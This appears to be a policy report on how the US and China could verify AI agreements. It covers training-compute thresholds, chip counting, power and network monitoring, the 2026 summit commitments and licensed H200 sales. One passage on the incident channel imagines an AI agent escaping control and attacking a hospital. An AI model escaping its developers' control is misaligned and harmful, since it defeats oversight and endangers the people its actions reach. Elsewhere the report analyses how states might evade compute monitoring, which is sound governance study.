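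Chips could help by signing a statement of which weights they have loaded, much as they can sign replies to a location check. Each country would have to trust the security of the other's chips. The agreement would also have to define what counts as the same model. Even a small amount of further training changes the hash of the weights, so every routine update would look like a new model. New tools, however, can make a model more capable without changing the hash.

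## A proposed limit on large training runs

A developer can keep a model secret, but a large training run still occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The strongest reply to the claim that the two countries can bargain only over hardware is that monitors who can find these chips may also be able to check what they are computing. The countries could then bargain over software as well.

Daley describes a possible agreement under which the United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it. National laws would require AI labs, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If it found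 a discrepancy, it could ask for access to the site.

Under the agreement, either country could train as large a model as it liked, as long as the other knew about it. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expects a short lead to become a lasting one. A country that did expect its lead to last would have reason to refuse, because the warning would help its rival respond.

### How large a run a cluster could do

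A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the example of a former American executive order that required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four set thresholds and would ban runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and one of these would start monitoring at 10²².

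Monitors can work out the largest run a cluster could have done:

largest run = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They spend much of a run waiting for data, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. For Huawei's Horinger data center over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the result is:

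81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations

Horinger would cross a threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 36 days. Even with only 36,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, it could do 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The satellite estimate is therefore good enough to show that the site needs monitoring. The agreement would again have to specify the number format, because using 8-bit numbers would double the number of operations.

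The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach four possible thresholds, using the same assumptions.

| Cluster | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| Colossus 2 (1.475 million H100e) | 28 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days | 20 days |

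Large sites are easy to find, but they can train models quickly, which leaves little time to react. If SpaceX's Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in two days, a monthly report would come far too late. Daley argues that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. The secretariat would need evidence during the run and a quick way to demand access.

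### Counting the chips

The first step is to list the chips and their locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a low-tech and a high-tech way to do this. In the low-tech approach, inspectors could visit declared data centers, count the chips, and install cameras to show that none leave. In the high-tech approach, the chips could report their own locations, which would require fewer visits but better protection against tampering.

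Scher and Thiergart apply the same reasoning to other checks. Most of the technology they would like to use needs years of research, but physical access can often replace it. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the work, inspections could start almost immediately. This claim is easy to accept because people already know how to count machines in a building, though MIRI has a strong interest in showing that an agreement is feasible, since it believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

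The difficulty is getting access for inspectors. Relying on that access instead of technology brings back the problem Coe and Vaynman described, in which monitoring that reassures one side may expose the other.

After counting the existing chips, inspectors would also need to track new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that this is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips, the memory for them, or the machines that produce them. It does not explain how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement. Huawei's chips come from factories in China, so American monitors would need access to those factories as well as to data centers.

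### Accounting for the chips' time

Monitors can know where chips are and still not know what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting," in which an operator records what its chips are used for and lets monitors check the record. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

A secret training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 40% of Horinger's computing capacity over 90 days, so the operator would have to account for the other 60% to rule one out. An operator willing to wait could spread the run over a year, using only about 10% of the site's capacity. Spread across all of the roughly 1.8 million H100e in China, the run would use about 0.4% of a year's computing. Ruling it out would then require accounting for more than 99% of the country's AI computing.

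Power meters alone fall far short of this. Kimpson and colleagues used measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a power reading could fail to rule out. The energy an operation needs varies with how the chip runs, so the same reading can fit very different amounts of work. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116% of the cluster's full capacity in the declared number format, exceeding 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. This worst case may not be achievable in practice, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 41%.

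The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work. If Horinger's chips performed like A100s, 41% of the site's peak capacity over 90 days would be about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold. At 5.9%, the total would be 3.7 × 10²⁵, well below it. But over a year, even 5.9% would exceed the threshold, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

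Monitors could instead try to recognize training from the pattern of a chip's electric current. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a published classifier that its developers had trained to resist evasion. The classifier caught all three test runs in which different jobs shared the hardware. But it also labeled every sample of one legitimate task, processing a user's prompt, as training, so an inspector using it would have raised constant false alarms about ordinary use. The measuring equipment differed from the developers', which may explain some of the errors.

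Limiting the connections between chips may work better. During training, chips exchange large amounts of data as they update the model, while a model answering questions mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links within the group and very slow links to everything else. Such a group could still serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but would not have to see any code. This limit would only suit sites whose operators had promised not to train large models there, since a declared training run needs fast links between groups.

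### Checking declared work against the records

For the remaining sites, monitors need to know that the operator's records are true. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a system with two main parts. The first is equipment in each data center that produces digital fingerprints (hashes) of the data it handles. The other country receives these fingerprints but not the data. The second is a neutral data center that both countries build and guard together. For each check, the operator sends the original data there, encrypted. The computers there confirm that it matches the earlier fingerprints, test whether the work complied with the rules, and release only the result.

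Some leading AI chips could already produce the fingerprints using confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data without either seeing the other's data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a state. The other option is to put the equipment on the network cables.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that fingerprints all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The operator must keep the original data, and the verifier later picks records at random and asks the operator to produce them. If an operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

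A large training run should be easier to catch. If monitors sampled records in proportion to the computing behind them, about 680 checks a year would have a 95% chance of selecting at least one record from a run that used 0.4% of China's AI computing. Spreading the run over many sites would not lower that chance, provided records from all of those sites could be sampled. The hard part is including every site and recognizing false records.

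Reruns of ordinary model use have given fairly good results. *DiFR* (2025) tested whether a verifier could tell that a provider had not run a model as declared. In experiments with three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, the method reliably detected large changes, such as substituting a heavily compressed version. When the tests mixed different chips and software, it sometimes missed the smallest changes, but those misses matter little for a rule about large training runs. But exact reruns of training have so far worked only for models far smaller than those an agreement would cover.

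The device that Cankaya and colleagues describe also has a more basic limit. It monitors the boundary of the site and is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out. To observe the work itself, inspectors would also need to tap the links between chips. Guards or cameras would also have to ensure that no data left by another route.

A failed check would not prove cheating, because a faulty chip or a software error could also cause a mismatch. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, therefore proposes that the two countries agree in advance on a series of further disclosures that would settle whether an anomaly was an accident. Otherwise, a cheater could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, or the agreement could collapse over false alarms.

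### Looking for undeclared clusters

These checks apply only to chips that monitors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden clusters is the first part of verification to fail as thresholds fall. Satellites can reliably detect sites of about 10,000 H100e if nobody is trying to hide them. In one test, a classifier for satellite images missed only four data centers, all smaller than 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100e fit in a shipping container.

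If a country actively concealed its clusters, monitors could not rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would take 289 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies some time to find it. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would take 29 days but would be difficult to hide. The estimate for unconcealed sites comes from a single study using public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

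Analysts can also use sales records to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data to a company. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work could trace many of the rest and leave roughly a million unaccounted for worldwide. That million is a loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. It does not rule out a dangerous one in China, where smugglers alone may have brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025.

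Verification would also need to cover the roughly one million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad. Daley acknowledges that for an agreement to work, other countries that host chips and cloud services would need to cooperate.

### Six layers and their timetables

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, combines these methods into six layers. Each is meant to provide separate evidence of compliance, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement.

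| Layer | Evidence it would give | What exists and what is missing | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Records of the chip's activity | Some chips have such features, but not ones secure enough against a state | Chip designs and software |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Suitable taps and methods of analysis are still missing | Cables inside data centers |
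| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals, compared with reruns | Sensors, sealed server cases and better predictions of power use are still missing | Sensors at the site and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Ready to set up | Safe ways for staff to make contact |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts from staff | Ready to set up | Staff at the monitored labs |
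| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and hacking | Already in use | None |

Baker and colleagues say a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. But the layers may not be fully independent. A government with secret access to a building might interfere with both the taps and the sensors, and one that chose a small, loyal staff could weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. The three layers that rely on people are the most readily available, but nobody knows how well they would work in this setting.

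The proposals also differ on how soon a system could be ready.

| Proposal | Usable at once | Still to build | Time needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence | Secure chips, taps, sensors and trusted computers | Depends on substantial research | Staff, then equipment in data centers |
| Harack and colleagues | Confidential computing on some chips | Network equipment and a neutral data center | Perhaps several months for equipment outside the chips, and several years for new features on chips | Joint inspection and constant monitoring of the hardware |
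| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors and cameras | Secure processors attached to existing chips, and trusted data centers | Under two years to design and test one such processor, and years for most other methods | Frequent physical access, falling as technology improves |
| Cankaya | Off-the-shelf parts | A complete, tested system | Aims for deployment in weeks or months | Taps, guards and inspections at each site |

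Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, but that states could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume that developers can spread training over many sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that governments use AI for secret work. This makes their conclusion more convincing than one that depends on favorable conditions.

The shorter estimates mostly concern individual devices. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to demonstrate their network device. Installing it at sites with 100,000 chips and defending it against state hackers would take much more work. Amodo, an engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is testing network taps and *DiFR* on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs racks of H100s whose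 checks a government-funded team tries to defeat, with a commitment to publish failures as well as successes. These first tests are useful but tiny compared with Horinger.

### Falling compute needs and gains after training

A fixed threshold would not stay meaningful even if training runs were monitored perfectly, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year, then after two years a run of about 10²⁵ operations could reach the capability that had once required 10²⁶. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e could complete that run in 32 days instead of 289.

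The two countries could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but monitors would then have to find ever smaller clusters. The countries could also restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, though some are not ready for use. Most of this evidence would come from people and software, so the agreement could no longer rely mainly on hardware that monitors can see.

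Developers can also improve a model after its main training run by training it further on a particular skill or letting it use more computation on each answer, as reasoning models do. Daley accepts that these methods can add new abilities without another large run. Daley considers training compute a good warning sign for now because large runs are visible, but thinks an agreement would have to change what it monitors as the technology changes.

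One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training. A cluster of 1,000 H100e could reach that limit in about three days but would be too small to identify reliably in satellite images. The limit might work at declared sites, but monitors could not rule out violations elsewhere. The agreement would also have to specify whether further training counts toward the original run's total. Otherwise, developers could divide one large run into several smaller ones.

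Cankaya considers total operations too coarse a measure to catch secret AI development and wants records detailed enough to identify every piece of work a model does. Those records would also cover gains made after training. But they would include customers' requests and the operator's own research, which makes the confidentiality problem worse.

### Secrets and the feedback loop

Daley's main concern is that the problems of verification make one another worse. If the United States limits the data it gives to monitors because it fears espionage, China becomes less sure that the United States is complying. Chinese officials who dislike the agreement can cite that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which make the United States more worried about espionage. The same could happen with the roles reversed.

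As AI improves, the tools that detect a forbidden training run could also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of simple compliance reports might show how often a lab runs experiments, and records of outages might show how reliable a country's chips are. Governments would have to consider what a rival could learn from today's records with future tools. Better monitoring might therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

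Daley responds by requiring "filterability," which means the monitoring system has to separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else that monitors might learn. The inspected country must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Before using the system, the two countries would test what else monitors could learn by asking many questions or combining the answers with other information.

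Cankaya's design would meet part of this requirement. An optical splitter, which divides the light in a fiber, would send the operator a copy of everything the verifier's equipment transmitted. The operator could recompute the fingerprints and confirm that nothing else had left the building. During a check, each country would examine the data on its own computer inside the operator's facility, and the system would release a result only if the two computers' results matched, so neither country would have to trust the other's chips. This matters because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a flaw in a chip by changing its materials, without altering the visible layout.

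Researchers have rarely measured how well low-disclosure checks work. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Power tests by Kimpson and colleagues give some idea of the tradeoff between limiting disclosure and detecting hidden computing. A meter alone discloses little but leaves a lot of room for hidden computing, and narrowing that room required much more information, including from reruns of the declared work. A secure facility for the reruns might keep that information from the other country, but none of these tests included one.

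Daley wants both countries to start testing such systems before they negotiate, so that opponents cannot easily invent new technical objections later. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too quickly for that pace, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests, which the two countries could begin separately or through unofficial groups.

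## What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held three summits in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. By the American account, they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The two governments have not attempted anything as demanding as a monitored limit on training runs. They also agreed on tariff cuts, and Washington announced Chinese pledges to buy American goods. American officials kept chip export controls out of the September talks, although Nvidia can count the chips it ships far more easily than either government can check how the other's military uses AI.

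### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The May summit produced little on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's official account explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed shared safety standards but reached no agreement, and that the US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up. The results on trade were more definite, and China agreed to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, according to Commersant's *China to buy 17 bil in US farm products*.

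In September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen those controls.

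China's Commerce Ministry then announced ten outcomes, listed in Global Times' *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026). Bessent and He would lead a dialogue on AI, which had already held its first session and would meet again before the end of November. The two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Each would cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, and tariffs on about 90% of the products would fall to the ordinary rate for members of the World Trade Organization. They also extended a tariff truce from November 10, 2026, to January 10, 2027. The White House added that China had agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in each of the next two years.

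Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. On November 20, Bessent announced the military pledge in a television interview.

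### The AI session due in November

The two governments published separate statements in September that gave slightly different dates for their next exchange. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as expecting it "by November 2026" and China's State Council as expecting it "in November 2026."

Before the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said AI would be a main subject there. He hoped to build a channel for reporting risks and to exchange standards for testing large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the summit, Xi called for closer communication to prevent AI safety risks, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence," the administration's name for AI. The account does not mention a session of the dialogue, testing standards or a working incident channel. Abiri's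 *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a November 24 commentary for the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the session as due that month.

It is therefore unclear whether Bessent and He held a separate session. The leaders' conversation might count as the exchange, because neither statement specified who had to attend. Both governments know whether their officials met, so the uncertainty mainly affects the public.

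### Which breaches would show

The commitments differ greatly in how easily the other side could detect a breach.

| Commitment | Kind of promise | What would reveal a breach | Could the other side tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold talks on AI | Deliver | No meeting takes place | Yes |
| Open a channel for AI incidents | Deliver | Nobody answers | Yes |
| Use the channel to report incidents (implied) | Disclose | Separate evidence of an unreported incident | Sometimes |
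| Keep people involved in military AI decisions | Refrain | Military records, software or an informant | Rarely |
| Cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods | Deliver | Importers still pay the old rate | Yes |
| Keep the tariff truce | Refrain | A government raises tariffs | Yes |
| Buy American coal and farm products | Deliver | Customs data | Yes, if both accept the target |

Neither government can break the tariff truce secretly, because a tariff works only if importers know about it and pay it. This makes the truce an exception among promises not to do something, which are usually the hardest kind to check. The planned tariff cuts are almost as safe to exchange, because they take effect on both sides at the same time and either government could reverse its own if the other failed to act. The governments still had not finalized the cuts by late November.

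Washington could test the incident channel by placing a call, but it could not tell whether China's silence meant there was nothing to report. If an AI agent escaped control at a Chinese company and damaged only Chinese systems, American officials might never hear of it. If the agent attacked an American hospital, they would see the damage but might not know that an AI system had caused it, or whose system it was. China would face the same problem with American companies.

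*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Neither government's quoted wording requires it to report anything. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more specific. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Either country could still have kept an incident secret, but if the other found out, it could have objected on the basis of an agreed rule.

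China's coal purchases are easy to measure because both countries record shipments at customs, but the two governments have not confirmed the same target. Enerdata's *China agrees to import at least 10 Mt of US coal* (2026) gives the White House figure of at least 10 million tons a year in 2027 and 2028. China's Commerce Ministry said only that lower tariffs would make imports easier in those years, and Beijing had not confirmed the tonnage, according to *China's '10 million tonnes' US coal bet is about more than energy* (2026). If customs data showed 7 million tons in 2027, Washington could say China had fallen 30% short, and Beijing could reply that it had never promised an amount.

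The pledge would require little of China. The country produced about 4.85 billion tons of coal in 2025, so 10 million tons is about 0.2% of its output and 2% of its imports. China bought more than 12 million tons of American coal in 2024, before the tariff dispute nearly ended the trade, so keeping the pledge would not fully restore it.

Because the $17 billion farm purchase target is set in dollars, China could meet it with fewer goods if prices rose, or miss it while buying the same amount if prices fell. China's separate pledge to buy at least 25 million tons of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 avoids this problem because it is set in tons.

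### Human control of military decisions

Bessent gave more than one version of the military pledge. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He later says the agreement requires a person to be involved before either side launches a major military operation. That would be a much narrower promise, because it covers the start of an operation but not how the armed forces choose targets afterwards. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, but did not mention military use.

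*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. If a Chinese officer approved a mission and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets and attacked them, American intelligence might track every drone and still not know whether anyone had reviewed the targets. Even with complete records, Washington might say that software had made the decisions, while Beijing said that the officer had.

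Inspectors could check that the software requires human approval, but a military could remove that requirement in an update after they left. Inspecting the software would also reveal how the military's weapons find and attack targets, so neither government is likely to allow it.

The pledge has a precedent in Lima, where President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed on November 16, 2024, that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement also had no inspections, but it covered a single decision, and both governments had strong reasons to comply because neither would gain much by letting software start a nuclear war without approval. The Pentagon had already adopted a similar policy in 2022. The United States and Russia similarly used the 2002 Moscow Treaty to write down reductions they already planned.

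The 2026 pledge is more tempting to break. Waiting for a person to approve each shot could mean losing a battle between drones or failing to defend a ship against many missiles. A military might therefore want more autonomy than the broader version of the pledge allows, especially if it suspects its rival is already using it. If one side cheated, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention, the other might not find out.

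### The licensed H200 sales

Washington treated chips differently. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department published the conditions. It later cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Stan.

The H200 has the same peak 8-bit performance as the H100, so one company's full allowance of 75,000 chips would equal 75,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That almost matches Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger data center. Ten full allowances would equal 750,000 H100e, about 85% of the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

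American officials could check most of the main conditions without entering China.

| Condition | How the United States could check it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The chips stay within the rule's performance limits | An independent laboratory in the United States tests them before export | Very little |
| China receives at most half as much of a product as American customers do | Nvidia's shipping records | Smuggled chips |
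| Each approved company buys at most 75,000 chips | Nvidia's delivery records | Resale, or purchases through another company |
| The US government receives 25% | Customs collects it when the chips enter the United States for testing | Very little |
| Buyers screen their customers and do not supply the military | Buyers' records and visits to data centers | Hidden users, including those who rent the chips remotely |

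Only the last condition depends heavily on cooperation inside China. Location checks of the kind Congress wants to require could show that a chip was still at the buyer's data center, but not whether the Chinese military was renting it. Any larger bargain over chips would have the same problem as the H200 sales, because Washington can count the chips it delivers much more easily than it can verify what happens to them afterwards.

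So far there has been little to check. A US trade official said very few chips had reached China and Hong Kong by July. Stan reported in September that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips Washington had licensed. On November 20, Bessent blamed "a paucity of orders" from China, which he said was trying to build its own chip industry. Both explanations could be true, because a company has little reason to order chips that customs may stop.

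Washington also contributed to the delay. It took over a month to turn the announcement into a licensing rule, whose conditions added testing and paperwork. Chinese buyers had reason to doubt the sales would last, because in 2025 Washington had banned and then re-allowed the weaker H20. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. But once Washington had issued licenses, the main obstacle seems to have been on the Chinese side.

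The United States can also ask for less in return for H200s if Beijing would rather protect Huawei's market than receive them. Chinese companies might still want the chips, but in a deal between governments, Beijing would decide what to give up for them. It might value more advanced Nvidia chips more highly, but Bessent said the H200 was still the most powerful chip China could buy under license.

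### A shortfall that everyone could see

The "Phase One" trade deal of January 2020 shows that a government can break a promise even when everyone can measure its performance. China agreed to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than the roughly $302 billion it would have bought at its 2017 rate, for a total of about $502 billion.

Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, compared this target with official trade data and found that China bought about $290 billion, or 58% of what it had promised. Since this was less than the $302 billion baseline, China bought none of the extra $200 billion. It came closest in farm products, at more than 80% of the target, and bought less than 40% of the energy it had promised.

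The agreement named both countries' official trade statistics as the measure of compliance. The two countries' figures did not match perfectly, but a shortfall of more than $200 billion was far too large for recording errors to explain. China was already well behind by the end of 2020, when it had bought less than 60% of the goods due that year and still faced a larger target for 2021.

The figures showed that China had missed the target, but not why. The pandemic disrupted trade and sharply reduced travel, which hurt American services exports. Boeing's troubles with the 737 MAX held back aircraft sales. The agreement provided for consultations if a natural disaster or another unforeseeable event delayed compliance, so China could argue about its responsibility without disputing the figures. Some of the targets were also so ambitious that China might have missed them even if it had acted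 in good faith.

Monitoring worked well, but enforcement was weak. No independent court could rule on the dispute, and the United States' final remedy was to impose tariffs or leave the deal. Washington already had high tariffs on many Chinese goods, so new ones would have hurt American importers further. It opened a formal investigation into China's compliance only in October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended. The same could happen with coal. Customs officers could count the shipments accurately, but Washington would still have to decide whether a shortfall was worth another trade dispute.

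### Why they agreed on what they could not check

Verification problems do not fully explain what Trump and Xi agreed on. They agreed to tariff cuts and purchases, which are countable, but also to a military pledge that cannot be counted in the same way. Chip exports stayed out of the talks even though Nvidia and customs officers can count legal shipments. Verification may still have mattered indirectly, because selling chips would be easier to justify in Washington if American officials could confirm that the Chinese military was not using them.

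Domestic politics explains more of what happened on chips. Members of both parties in Congress want tighter controls, and Bessent had acknowledged differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the AI dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." A binding agreement with inspectors would be hard to reconcile with that position. Beijing seems to have valued building a domestic chip industry more than the compute Chinese companies could gain from the H200.

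Washington may also think its best chips are too valuable to trade. Bessent said that American labs had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. If so, even perfect verification of how China used the chips would not persuade Washington to trade them unless China offered something worth more than the lead.

The best explanation for the AI commitments is that they were vague and required little of either government. Neither had to give up a weapon, close a data center or admit an inspector, and each can interpret "incident" and "involved" to suit itself. Both leaders could present the pledges as progress at home and abroad, and neither risked much if the other cheated. The two governments were vague even about trade they could have measured. In Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026), the White House says the two sides are working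 to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels," although customs data would allow a target in tons.

Trump and Xi could have made the same promises in May, when AI was already on the agenda, so the fact that the promises were easy to make does not explain why they came in September. By then, prominent figures in technology and politics had been calling for stricter rules for several weeks, and American officials planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks in the talks. Growing concern about AI probably made an agreement more useful to both leaders. If they share that concern, the dialogue and the channel could help in a crisis even though neither side can verify what the other reports.

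The two governments came closest to an offset involving chips through a less formal arrangement. DigiChina's *Forum* describes how, as tensions eased, the United States relaxed some controls on AI chips, including the H200, and China suspended its controls on rare earths until November 2026. Each could see whether the other issued licenses and whether goods arrived, and could restore its own controls if the other held back. Neither had to verify how the other used what it received. The September extension of the truce moved the next deadline to January 10, 2027, leaving Trump and Xi to discuss the truce's future at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

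## A worked exchange of chips for limits on Chinese computing

In a hypothetical bargain, the United States delivers chips worth 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) to China, and China accepts a limit on its AI in return. The chips could be H200s, each worth about one H100e. The scale is realistic, since each approved Chinese company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 H200s, though most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The delivery would add nearly 6% to the roughly 1.8 million H100e of compute inside China. Huawei would need about six weeks to make as much at its expected 2026 rate.

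China could count and test every chip, so it would know what it was getting. What Washington would know depends on what China promised.

### Four Chinese promises

China could promise to add no compute at listed sites. Suppose the list covers Horinger and the data centers at Ulanqab and Wuhu, which Cottier and Bye think may match it. If each holds 81,000 H100e, the total is 243,000. With satellite images alone, the 90% interval for Horinger runs from about 0.4 to 1.7 times the estimate. If analysts made the same error at all three sites, for example by misjudging how full the racks are, the 90% interval for the total would run from 108,000 to 423,000. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, but the interval would still be about 180,000 wide. China could therefore add as much compute as it had just received without Washington being sure of it. If all three sites have as many empty racks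 as the Horinger area is reported to have, China could add about 77,000 H100e by filling them, without any construction.

Inspectors could remove most of this error by counting the chips. But China could then put its new chips at unlisted sites, which the cap doesn't cover. If it did cover them, monitors would have to find those sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a verification system is roughly as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part, because a cheater will choose the easiest route. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching extra chips at listed sites and a 15% chance of finding them elsewhere, Washington should plan on a 15% chance of catching a violation. Many chips could be hidden, since the 90% interval for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100e wide, thirteen times the American delivery.

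Washington would also have to judge how much a cap would achieve if China kept to it. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100e in late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, so a freeze there would hold back 60,000 H100e. Freezes at three similar sites would hold back 180,000, but only if Huawei didn't sell those chips to other buyers.

A power cap is easier to check by satellite, but it would allow more computing if China installed American chips, which do more per megawatt. Suppose China agreed to keep Horinger at 170 megawatts (MW) of IT power. At about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, 100,000 H200s would need 100 MW. To stay within the cap, Huawei would have to remove chips worth about 48,000 H100e, which it could install elsewhere. The site would then hold about 133,000 H100e instead of 81,000. To hold the site at its present compute, Washington would have to ask for a cap of about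 81 MW, if it assumed China would fill the site with H200s.

If China instead promised not to distill American models, American companies would probably catch only large-scale violations. Washington would also struggle to decide how many chips to offer in return. Nobody has established how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, so the promise could be worth much more than 100,000 H100e or much less.

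American testers could check a capability ceiling only on released models. The ceiling might also have no effect at first. For example, a ceiling of ten tasks on the hacking test ExploitBench would not yet restrict Kimi K3. Washington would be supplying chips now in exchange for a limit that might matter only later, and the chips would help Chinese developers reach that limit sooner.

### How a buyer discounts a promise

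A simple calculation shows how doubt affects the price:

expected value = chance that China keeps the promise × value if it does

Suppose a Chinese limit would be worth as much to Washington as 150,000 H100e if China kept it. If Washington thinks China is 90% likely to comply, the promise is worth 135,000 H100e, more than the chips it is giving up. At 50% it is worth only 75,000, and Washington should refuse. The break-even point is a 67% chance of compliance.

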